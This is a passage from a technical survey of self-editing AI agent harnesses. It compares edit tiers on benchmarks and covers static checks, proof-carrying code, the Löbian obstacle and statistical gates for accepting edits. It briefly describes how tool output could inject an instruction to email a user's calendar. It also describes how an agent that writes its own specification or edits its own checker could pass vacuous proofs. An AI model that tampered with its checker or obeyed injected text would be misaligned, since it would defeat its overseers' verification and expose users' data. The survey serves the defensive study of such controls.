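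On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs not used in development, the evolved harness scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The evolved harness also used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of models from three other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points. Wide edit rights produced a generally useful harness in this case, but its advantage in accuracy nearly disappeared on SWE-bench Verified.

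The editing agent was also poor at predicting which tasks its edits would break. About 34% of the fixes it predicted came true, and it predicted 51% of the fixes that occurred, roughly five times better than chance. About 12% of the regressions it predicted came true, and it predicted 11% of the regressions that occurred, only about twice as good as chance. Unforeseen regressions therefore cancel some of the potential gain from a wider tier.

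### Why component tests disagree

In *EvoGroup*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of swap on an agent that answers questions about long group conversations, and the components ranked very differently. Their agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they scored it on 1,680 questions not used in its development.

| Component changed | Terminal tasks (Lin and colleagues) | Group conversations (Xu and colleagues) |
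|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 71.07% |
| System prompt | −2.3 points | +7.41 points |
| Memory | +5.6 | +1.47 |
| Tools | +3.3 | +10.90 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +1.27 |
| Skills | Not tested alone | +0.86 |
| All evolved components | +7.3 | +18.51 |

The agents' starting tools probably explain part of the difference. The terminal agent started with a shell and could already do almost anything, so it mainly needed advice. The conversation agent started with six simple tools for listing, reading, searching and writing files and records. It could not run code, and new tools gave it new abilities.

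A third system fits this explanation. Cheng, Liu and colleagues' *Mem2Evolve* (2026) tests an agent running on GPT-5-chat that starts with only web search and builds more tools as it needs them. The agent averaged 70.24% across eight benchmarks. Removing its ability to create tools lowered that average by 10.28 points, to 59.96%, while removing its memory of how earlier tasks had gone instead lowered it by 4.73 points. The three studies used different tasks and models, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it gives deployers some reason to expect that forbidding an agent to write tools will reduce performance most when its existing tools are weak.

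### Text edits against code edits

Developing one harness with code edits and another without them is a more direct approach than swapping components of a harness that has already evolved. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemPro* for the software that stores and retrieves an agent's memories. In MemPro, an editing model can change both the prompts and the code of this software, and it keeps a tree of earlier versions so it can return to a good one. When the researchers forbade code edits and kept everything else the same, the score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, clearly dropped.

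MemPro also outperformed GEPA, a well-known method that improves prompts by having a model reflect on records of past runs. After 15 rounds MemPro led by 2.1 to 5.4 points across two benchmarks and two models. After five rounds it led by only 0.2 to 2.4 points, so the performance lost by editing only prompts depended on how long the search for code edits ran.

In one MemPro run, a code change that made the software combine memories differently for different kinds of question raised accuracy from 79.10% to 80.88%. Another code change made it search further when a question needed broad evidence. Editing the prompt can encourage such behavior, but it can't change a retrieval step that runs before the model receives any input.

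*SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) gives a similar comparison for work on spreadsheets. Its basic method edits only a skill document, and an extension called HarnessOpt also edits the harness's code. Wei and colleagues collected the scores on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing:

| Model | Start | Skill text only | Code only | Both | Share of the full gain from skill text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
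| GPT-5.4-nano | 29.89% | 66.19% | 76.51% | 77.58% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.21% | 73.31% | 81.14% | 82.56% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.86% | 79.36% | 83.63% | 85.05% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.37% | 79.72% | 83.63% | 85.77% | 88% |

Forbidding code edits lowered scores by 6 to 11 points, with the largest loss for the smallest model. The code edits improved spreadsheet previews, added output checks and helped the agent recover when a tool failed. The usual loss is probably smaller. *SkillOpt-Lite* reports that on most of its six datasets the harness was already good enough or barely changed, and its developers concentrated on SpreadsheetBench because it was difficult. Wei and colleagues add that the comparison doesn't hold the methods' costs equal.

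Added text can also lower scores on the same benchmark. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 48.6% to 53.1% as its harness gained feedback, limited repair and revision. Every ready-made skill added after that lowered the score. A fixed procedure can distract a model from the workbook it is given, whereas the skill text in *SkillOpt-Lite* had been adjusted to the task over many rounds.

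### When there is little to gain from any edit

The performance lost by using a narrow tier can't exceed what the widest tier would have gained, and sometimes that gain is almost nothing. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied one self-editing procedure to software repair in eight programming languages with three models, for 24 combinations. The agent could edit its prompt, workflow hooks, memory and tools. Each combination had 20 problems for development, 50 new ones for the final test, and the same limits on steps, cost and number of runs.

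The evolved harness beat the minimal starting harness in most of the 24 combinations, and it matched or beat mini-SWE-agent, a respected hand-built harness, in 14. It brought no gain in Python with any model, and little gain in any language with GPT-5-mini.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to rules that prevent careless mistakes, such as editing a test file and so conflicting with the official tests, submitting code that doesn't compile, or failing to run the relevant test before submitting. In C++, 70% of the mistakes their software could detect were code that didn't compile. In Python such mistakes were rare. GPT-5-mini also made few of them, and failed because it couldn't find the faulty code or work out a correct repair. A rule in a harness can't supply that ability, so wider permissions would have helped these agents very little.

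One further test comes close to measuring what memory alone can do. The researchers condensed the memory rules from all the languages into ten general guidelines and gave an agent only those. They then calculated the share of the full gain that it kept:

ρ = (score with guidelines − starting score) / (score with the fully evolved harness − starting score)

The guidelines kept all of the gain in Go and JavaScript (108% and 113%), but only 68% in Java, 65% in C++ and 48% in TypeScript. They included no build commands or file locations, which the fully evolved harnesses for Java, C++ and TypeScript relied on. A memory file can hold build commands, so an agent that wrote its own memory for one language might lose less. The guidelines also came from agents that had been free to edit everything.

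### Faults that no text edit can reach

Cai and colleagues also count corrupted session data, and skills that interfere with each other when they run at the same time, among the control-code bugs that changing a prompt cannot fix. For such faults, a tier that allows only text edits has an approximation error that no amount of learning can remove. They argue that these faults make up a growing share of failures as harnesses become more complex, but they give no figures for estimating how much performance a typical agent would lose.

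Their experiment doesn't settle the question either. One round of source-code editing raised the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.25 to 0.61 on four tasks. These were Chinese and English versions of two tasks, an audit of support tickets and a check on failed restocking jobs. The system had developed the edit using the same four tasks. The score on the English restocking task rose from 0.21 to 0.90, while the other three ended between 0.46 and 0.55, below the pass mark of 0.75.

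Cai and colleagues didn't test a prompt edit on these tasks, so the gain of 0.36 is the benefit of one code change over no change. A sentence in the system prompt might have prevented at least some of the combined shell commands that the code change blocks.

### Where wider edit rights did not help

Prompt editing is a strong baseline for wider tiers to beat. In its developers' tests, the prompt editor GEPA outperformed GRPO, a method that retrains a model's weights by reinforcement learning, and needed fewer trial runs. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GEPA also had the highest average of any method except MemPro in three of the four pairings of benchmark and model.

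*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that edit memory, prompts and code while the agent's supply of tools, skills or helper agents grew in stages. Its 802 tasks come from EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers work in business software, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers a wide range of professional tasks. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-5. GEPA edited prompts, and a method called Meta-Harness edited code. The figures are the percentage of tasks passed.

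| What grew, and task source | No learning | Best memory method | GEPA (prompts) | Meta-Harness (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, business software | 30.2 | 38.6 | 31.9 | 35.2 |
| Tools, professional tasks | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Skills, business software | 18.9 | 21.6 | 24.1 | 19.4 |
| Skills, professional tasks | 8.3 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Helper agents, business software | 8.8 | 18.2 | 14.9 | 18.5 |
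| Helper agents, professional tasks | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

Code editing came first in only one row, by 0.3 points. The memory column has an unfair advantage because it shows the best of several methods in each row, some of which use teams of agents. Even so, GEPA alone beat code editing in two rows and tied it in another. On the professional tasks, code editing never beat the agent that learned nothing. Since code can express anything a prompt can, this pattern can't come from approximation error. More likely, the code-editing method didn't find good edits, or found edits that worked on its practice tasks but not on the test.

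Enlarging the harness also lowered performance in itself. Ke and colleagues ran agents that learned nothing while outsiders added to their harness, and measured performance on tasks the agents could already attempt with a smaller harness. Adding tools lowered performance by 12.1%, adding skills by 13.8% and adding helper agents by 46.4%. The agents still had everything the old tasks required, but they had to find it among more alternatives. An agent that keeps adding tools to itself would presumably face the same problem.

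Ke and colleagues tested something close to perfect tool selection by giving agents exactly the tools that each task required. On the business tasks, the pass rate was 26.0%, lower than the 30.2% with the full catalog, but the agent used 27 million tokens instead of 76 million. Letting an agent switch off tools it doesn't need may therefore do more to save money than to improve accuracy.

### Which comparisons are fair

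A fair estimate of the performance lost under a tier would vary only the permitted edits. It would use the same model to do the tasks, the same proposer (the model that writes the edits), the same budget, and the same set of new tasks for the final score.

MemPro's run without code edits comes closest to isolating the effect of allowing fewer kinds of edit, because it uses the same proposer and loop as the full version and differs only in whether the proposer may change code. The comparison with GEPA is slightly less controlled because GEPA searches differently, but Liu and colleagues aligned the settings, and the two methods used similar numbers of tokens to answer questions.

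Ke and colleagues keep the task model and run conditions the same, but each method has its own procedure for proposing edits. Token use also varies. In the business-software test with growing tools, GEPA and Meta-Harness each used about 100 million tokens, so the 3.3-point advantage for code there is a reasonable like-for-like figure, but the best memory method used 148 million.

Yang and colleagues match the budgets and use the same model as agent and proposer, but their main comparison is between full self-editing and none. It therefore puts an upper limit on the loss without showing how much comes from each tier. Both Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues keep the task model the same when they swap components, but each component comes from a process that was free to change all of them. HarnessOpt and skill-only editing use the same task model but differ in cost. The agents in AppWorld-P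 all use the same model, but those with checkers get extra attempts.

Most of the differences are also small for a test of 89 tasks, and confirming a gain of two or three points would take far more tasks.

### Estimating the loss for a particular agent

A deployer can make a first estimate by identifying, for each of the agent's past failures, the narrowest tier of edits that could have prevented it. Suppose a booking assistant has failed 100 times. In 70 cases it lacked a rule that a memory entry could state, in 20 it miscalculated a time zone, and in 10 its control loop sent a request twice. An assistant that may edit only its memory could at best eliminate 70 of these failures. If an engineer installs a time-zone converter, that maximum rises to 90. Forbidding code edits therefore means that an engineer must spend time installing the converter, and that the 10 control-loop failures remain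 possible until someone repairs the loop by hand.

The table below gives rough estimates of the performance loss for an agent without such a record. Losses are in percentage points compared with the widest edits in the same study, and a negative number means the narrower tier did better. The figures for tool selection are upper limits on the loss because they assume that switching tools adds nothing. The figures for typed patches assume a list of operations that covers only tools, checks and hooks. They are optimistic because most come from studies in which those components could contain any code.

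| Kind of task | Tool selection | Memory writes | Prompt edits | Typed patches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules about wording or format | 93–100 | 0–7 | 0–7 | Probably near 0 | Gan and colleagues |
| Exact calculation or running totals, with no interpreter | The whole gain, unless a suitable tool is installed | 33–78 | 33–78 | 0–39 for a checker | Gan and colleagues |
| Command-line work with a shell | 7 | 2–8 | 5–10 | 4–5 | Lin and colleagues |
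| Spreadsheet editing | 45–54 | Not measured | 6–11, for skill documents | 1–2 | Wei and colleagues |
| Questions about long conversations | 19 | 17 | 2–11 | 8–17 | Xu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Business and professional workflows | −1 to 10 | −3 to 0 | −5 to 4 | Not measured | Ke and colleagues |
| Faults in routing, hooks or stored state | The whole repair | The whole repair | The whole repair | None if an operation covers the fault, otherwise the whole repair | Cai and colleagues, by argument only |

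## Checking an edit before it runs: types, static analysis and proofs

Choosing a narrower tier sacrifices performance, which makes sense only if it lets the deployer verify more about an edit before adopting it. A program can check some edits in milliseconds without running the agent. For other edits, nobody knows how to prove anything useful in advance, and these don't always have the widest permissions.

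### What the tier alone guarantees

Tool selection is the easiest tier to check, because nobody has to check every possible selection. If none of the installed tools can reach the network, no selection of them can. Properties that involve several tools are harder to check. For example, if one tool can read private files and another can send email, only a selection with both can leak the files.

A program can check the length and format of a memory entry or prompt edit and, like the host in Synapse, make sure that the rest of the text stays the same. These checks don't predict what the model will do after reading the new text, but the installed tools still limit what it can do.

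The list of operations for a typed patch has checks built in. When an agent may write arbitrary code, the tier itself guarantees almost nothing, so the deployer has to examine each edit by static analysis (studying a program's text without running it) or ask for a proof.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on all such examinations. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on behavior (which outputs the program gives for which inputs) and some programs have it while others don't. One such property is "never returns a time that clashes with the calendar it was given". The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than 200 lines", because two programs with the same behavior can differ in length.

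The proof shows that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a procedure *D* decides some property *P*. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks *P* (if it has *P*, the same argument works for "not *P*"). Some other program *g* must have *P*. Now take any program *m* and any input *x*, and write a new program *h* that does two things:

1. Run *m* on *x* and ignore the result.
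2. Run *g* on whatever input *h* received.

If *m* halts on *x*, then *h* behaves exactly like *g* and has *P*. If *m* never halts, *h* never reaches its second step, so it runs forever and lacks *P*. Applying *D* to *h* would therefore settle whether *m* halts on *x*. Since Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case, *D* can't exist.

This means that no gate can accept all the rewrites of a tool that never return a clashing time and no others. Any gate that always reaches a decision will sometimes accept a bad rewrite or reject a good one.

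The theorem still allows people to prove that a particular program has the property. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) contrasts the impossibility of a fully automatic proof machine with successes such as CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The theorem doesn't cover languages too weak to express every program. If a language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it halts, and many other questions become decidable too. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier relies on restrictions of this sort.

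Schmidhuber also points out that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. But a finite set of possible inputs can still be too large to check one by one. A file of up to 64 MB has more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so a claim about all of them needs a general argument.

Static analysis can also be useful when it errs only by raising false alarms. Suppose a tool subtracts travel time from the gap between two appointments. If the gap is 0 to 480 minutes and the travel time is 0 to 90, an analysis that tracks only ranges calculates a result between −90 and 480. It warns that the result may be negative, even if the surrounding code makes that impossible. An analysis is called sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it covers, which means accepting some false alarms. Many popular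 bug-finding tools are not sound, so a clean report from one of them does not prove that the code is free of the faults it checks for.

### Typed patches for running programs

Engineers have long needed to change programs that can't stop, such as those running telephone exchanges and busy servers. Dynamic software updating replaces parts of a program while it runs. *Dynamic Software Updating* (2001), by Michael Hicks, Jonathan Moore and Scott Nettles, presents a system in which a patch contains new code and, if the data format changes, a function that converts existing data. The system checks the patch's types against those of the running program before the patch takes effect.

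Suppose a patch changes the booking assistant's `book` tool to require a duration as well as a start time. The control loop supplies only a start time, so the checker rejects the patch unless the patch also updates the loop or includes an adapter that fills in a duration. If the program keeps a list of bookings in the old format, the patch must convert those as well.

A patch can also cause errors if it arrives at the wrong time. The control loop might fetch a booking in the old format just before the patch arrives, then pass it to new code that expects the new format. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2005), by Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues, describes an analysis that finds points in a program where an update is safe because the code still to run doesn't depend on the old format. An agent that loads edits only between tasks avoids most of this problem, but its memory file carries over and may still need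 converting.

Type checks guarantee that no function receives data of the wrong type, but a value of the right type can still be wrong. For example, a patch that swaps a booking's start and end times passes because both are times.

*HarnessX* applies the same idea to agents. Each component receives one kind of event and must pass on the same kind, so the editing model can insert or remove a component without breaking the types of its neighbors. However, the control loop doesn't enforce the rules on what a component may modify until the component has run. An edit that tampers with a read-only field could therefore pass the earlier checks and stop a later task with an error.

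### A patch that may not use the network

Types can also limit what a tool does to the outside world. The booking assistant's `book_if_free` tool ignores travel time, so suppose the agent proposes a patch that adds this helper:

`travel_minutes : (Place, Place) → Minutes ! {read_files}`

The part before the exclamation mark is an ordinary type, which means the tool takes two places and returns a number of minutes. The set after it lists the tool's declared effects, which are the only ways the tool may act on anything outside itself. This tool may read files, such as a stored table of distances, but may not use the network.

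The checker computes the effects of the code from its parts:

- eff(*a* then *b*) = eff(*a*) ∪ eff(*b*)
- eff(if *c* then *a* else *b*) = eff(*c*) ∪ eff(*a*) ∪ eff(*b*)
- eff(call *f*) = the declared effects of *f*, plus those of computing its inputs

It accepts the patch if the total is a subset of {`read_files`}.

In the agent's first draft, the tool looks up the two places in the table. If the pair is missing, it calls `http_get` to ask a map service. The declared effect of `http_get` is `network`, so the total is {`read_files`, `network`} and the checker rejects the draft without running it. In the second draft, the tool returns 30 minutes for a missing pair. The total is now {`read_files`}, and the checker accepts the draft, again without running it.

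A third draft might contain the line "if 1 = 2, call `http_get`". That line could never use the network, but the checker would still reject the draft because the rule for "if" counts both branches. The checker avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem by testing whether any part of the text could use the network, rather than whether the program ever will, so it rejects some harmless programs.

The guarantee depends on the language having no other routes to the network. Ordinary Python has many, since a program can run a string as code or load a library that calls the operating system directly. A deployer would need a restricted language, or a checker that rejects code using those features. The declared effects of the basic operations also have to be correct. For example, reading a file causes network traffic if the file is on a network drive.

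The return type matters as much as the effects. `travel_minutes` can return only a number to the model. If it returned text, the text could include "email this calendar to the following address", and the model might comply by using a different tool. The effect check would miss this because it covers only the tool itself, not what the agent does with the tool's output.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced a more flexible method, proof-carrying code, in 1996. It makes whoever supplies a program responsible for showing that the program is safe:

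1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "no network calls".
2. The proposer sends the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver works out from the code and the policy exactly which statement needs proving.
4. A small program checks that the proof establishes that statement.

The third step stops a proposer from proving something easier than the required statement. It also makes tampering harmless, because changing the code afterward also changes the required statement, and the old proof passes only if it shows that the altered code is safe too.

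Proofs can allow more than effect types can. For the third draft of `travel_minutes`, the proposer could prove that the call to `http_get` never happens because 1 never equals 2. But someone has to find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this division of labor suits language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The receiver has to trust only the checker, the policy and the description of how the machine runs code.

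That trusted part can be small compared with the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checks. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine-code semantics, which people have to get right.

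### Rewriting only after a proof of improvement

A safety policy rules out certain harms, but an edit can obey the policy and still make the agent worse. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a more demanding rule. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program for its tasks and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the cost of each action, what is known about the environment, and a utility function *u*, typically the expected total of future rewards. The search builds proofs only from these axioms and valid rules of inference. It adopts a candidate rewrite when it has proved

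*u*[*s*(*t*₁) with switch = 1, *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) with switch = 0, *Env*(*t*₁)]

Here *s* is the machine's internal state, *Env* is the state of the environment and *t*₁ is the moment of decision. Setting the switch to 1 runs the rewrite, while setting it to 0 continues the current program, which would keep looking for other rewrites. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of anything better that the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite adopted under this rule is globally optimal, in the sense that adopting it beats waiting for an alternative.

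The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. To justify replacing a subroutine with one that runs twice as fast, for example, it may only have to prove that the change will save more time than it takes to make. But it must reject every improvement that it can't prove useful, even if it has unlimited computing power. And if its axioms describe the environment wrongly, it can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

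For an agent built on a language model, there is no practical way to prove that a prompt edit will raise expected utility, mainly because nobody can write down axioms that predict how the model will respond to the changed prompt.

### The Löbian obstacle

A different problem arises when an edit replaces the part of the agent that judges later edits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

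Suppose an agent accepts an edit only if a formal system *T* proves that the edit is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule, with the same *T*, but searches for edits more cleverly. The agent can't foresee every edit the successor will accept, so it needs a general argument that they will all be safe. The obvious argument is that the successor will accept only edits that *T* proves safe, and whatever *T* proves is true.

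To use this argument, the agent must prove within *T* that *T*'s proofs can be relied on. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". For every statement φ of the form "this edit is safe", *T* would have to prove

□φ → φ

Löb's theorem (1955) shows that this is almost never possible. If *T* proves □φ → φ (that φ is true if *T* can prove it), then *T* also proves φ. *T* can therefore prove □φ → φ for the claim that an edit is safe only if it can already prove that claim. If *T* proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

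The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, chosen so that *T* proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ):

1. If *T* proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, since it can verify its own proofs, so it proves φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, and so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption *T* proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
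4. *T* can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that *T* is consistent. The theorem then reduces to Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The obstacle applies only to general trust. An agent can still approve a successor whose decisions it can follow one by one, such as one that provably makes the same choices as the current version.

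One proposed answer is to let the successor use a weaker formal system, which *T* can prove reliable. But each generation must then use a weaker system than the last, and an agent that starts with a finite stack of systems eventually runs out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline, but they regarded the problem as only partly solved.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano and colleagues proved that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfect. They showed that such a system exists but gave no usable way to build it. Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that gradually learns to trust its later beliefs, but it is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only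 in the long run.

A deployer can usually avoid the question by putting the proof checker outside the agent. The successor then has to submit each edit with a proof to the same checker, so nobody needs to prove that the successor's judgment is sound. This works only while write protection stops the agent from changing the checker, and it doesn't help an agent that must decide whether to replace its own checker.

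### Why a prompt edit can be harder to verify than a code edit

In one sense, edits become less verifiable as they become more expressive. If an edit space *E* is part of a larger one *E′*, then anything true of every edit in *E′* is also true of every edit in *E*. Enlarging an edit space can therefore remove guarantees that come from the space alone, but never add them.

But that claim concerns what the deployer knows before seeing a particular edit. Once an edit has been proposed, how much anyone can prove about it depends mostly on what will read it.

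The booking assistant's double-booking could be fixed in at least two ways. One is to add a sentence to the system prompt: "Always call `read_calendar` before booking." Anyone can see what the sentence is for, but its effect depends on how the model responds to it. The model's arithmetic is exactly defined, so anyone can run it to see what it does with a given input. But there is no formal description of how the sentence changes the model's output across all the conversations it might have, and no practical way to prove that the model will always comply.

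The other fix is a 40-line rewrite of `book` that reads the calendar, returns "busy" if there is a clash and otherwise makes the booking. This edit is longer and belongs to the widest tier, but each of its statements has an exact meaning. A prover could therefore show that for every requested time and every possible calendar, the tool makes a booking only if the calendar it read shows no clash. Because the proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests, it still holds if the model ignores its instructions or the deployer switches to a different model.

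The proof needs assumptions about everything outside the tool. If the user adds an appointment after the tool reads the calendar but before it books, the tool can still cause a clash. The assistant might also have another tool that makes bookings without this check.

Code loses this advantage when its effect depends on what the model does next, as with the written hint in Cai and colleagues' source-code fix.

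Agents that write formal proofs are a useful test case because a program checks everything they produce. In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026), such agents edited their own workflows, including how they looked up earlier results and when they retried. As long as the checker and the theorem statements stay fixed, no workflow edit can get a false proof accepted. But nobody could prove in advance that an edit would help the agent solve more problems. Of the 79 edits the researchers measured, 27 lowered the success rate, including 20 of the 51 quick repairs made without an explanation of the failure.

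In one example, the agent failed because it lacked a relevant result, so it increased the number of results it retrieved to 20. The text then exceeded the model's limit, so the agent cut the number to 15, missed an important result, and raised it to 18, which exceeded the limit again. The real fault was that the lookup ranked results badly. Each edit changes a single number, and a type checker would accept all of them.

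### Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

The labor involved has long been the best argument against requiring proofs for code. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the formal-verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

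The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the library didn't crash on the inputs tried. The researchers turned each test into a formal claim that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such claims for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and that the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

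OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, but a trusted checker makes this unnecessary. Trying to prove the claims also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in `libexpat`, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to repaired versions.

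The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They cover only the chosen entry points, and a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

Other teams soon overcame some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, a far more common type of processor. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs for `libsignal` cover unmodified code and go well beyond crashes, to properties such as whether past messages stay secret after an attacker steals a key.

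### What cheaper proofs change for code edits

Since proofs take this little effort to produce, a deployer could permit code edits only if each comes with a proof of certain properties. For a harness, the most useful properties would hold no matter what text the model returns. For example, a proof could show that the control loop never runs a payment tool without the user's approval and never writes outside one folder.

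Formal methods have already found bugs in harness code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order of simultaneous events. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but they stress that a proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

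*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass verification without being proved correct. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems, in a form that the verifier Dafny could check. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied the result to a separately defined specification. The pipeline supplied the expected answers as assumptions, so Dafny did not prove them. The researchers point out that a program without a separate specification can still contain a meaningful condition, so 1.9% is not the share of worthwhile proofs.

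Requiring a specification helps, but the specification can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their system ties every verified component to a specification, yet 11% of the verified programs in one set of Rust problems and 15% in another failed hidden tests.

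An agent that proposes an edit to itself should therefore not control the specification for that edit. If it writes both the code and the claim about the code, it can make the claim trivial, even unintentionally. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about AI-written proofs, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and comparing each finished proof with them, because a proof that compiles may prove something other than the intended theorem. For the booking assistant, a person would write "no booking without a calendar check" once, and every later rewrite of `book` would have to satisfy it.

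Proofs are also hard to keep up to date, because each edit can invalidate part of an earlier proof and a system like Lin and colleagues' produces a new round of edits every few hours. Many harnesses are written in Python and handle several tasks at once, while Anthropic's proofs cover compiled, single-threaded programs. Proofs are therefore most practical for a small, stable core of the harness, such as the code that runs tools and requests approval. Within that core, a code edit with a proof can be safer to permit than a prompt edit without one.

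### Provable properties in each tier

The table assumes that the agent cannot edit the checker or the specifications, and that no installed tool lets it make edits from a wider tier.

| Tier | What a program can check for any edit | What a proof can add | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | Every selected tool exists, and no forbidden pair of tools is active together | Limits on what each installed tool can do | Which tool the model will call, and whether the choice is sensible |
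| Memory writes | Length, format and origin of the entry | No entry can give the agent a tool or privilege it lacks | Whether the model will find the entry, believe it and follow it |
| Prompt edits | Which lines changed, and that the others did not | No wording can give the agent a tool or privilege it lacks | How the new wording changes the model's behavior |
| Typed patches | The operation is on the list, the target exists, and types and declared effects match | A condition holds on every call, whatever the model requests | Whether it is the right condition, and the effect of any free text in the patch |
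| Arbitrary code rewriting | That the code parses, plus whatever types and sound analysis can show for the language | No crashes, no network access or no skipped approval, for all inputs within stated limits | Whether the edit improves performance, and anything the specification leaves out |

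## Testing an edit when its effect cannot be proved

When no one can prove that an edit will improve an agent, the deployer has to run the edited agent on a sample of tasks. Samples are limited and agents' results vary from run to run, so the gate needs a rule for how large a measured gain must be for the edit to pass.

### Keeping every edit that scores higher

The usual rule is to keep an edit if it scores higher than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule in a setting where almost no improvement was possible. Small Qwen2.5 models, which chose their words partly at random, solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their system prompt. The gate applying this rule compared scores on the same 40 problems in every round. It accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, but 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement on a separate set of 120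 problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

An edit can also raise the average while breaking individual tasks. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied the usual rule to skill documents, with four models and five benchmarks. Accepted edits broke 2.4% to 45.6% of the tasks the agent had already solved.

Both studies replace the rule with a paired test. The gate runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where the results differ, which are either fixes or regressions. If an edit has no real effect, each difference is as likely to be a fix as a regression. Eight fixes and no regressions would then occur once in 256 trials, so that result is good evidence of an improvement. But five or more fixes among eight differences would occur 36% of the time.

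ZayxShawn's gate turns this test into a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each fix and by 0.5 after each regression, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. For a useless edit, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the gate checks the stake. Eight fixes in a row are enough, but one regression raises the number needed to ten. In the same experiment, this gate accepted fewer than one edit per run.

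Wang, Xia and colleagues' gate can also count a regression more heavily than a fix. With the same proposer and budget, it raised final scores by 8.73 points on average, so stricter acceptance helped performance in their tests. However, both gates limit the error only within each comparison. Because they reuse the same tasks from round to round, neither limits the chance of accepting a bad edit at some point during a run.

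### A margin that covers the whole run
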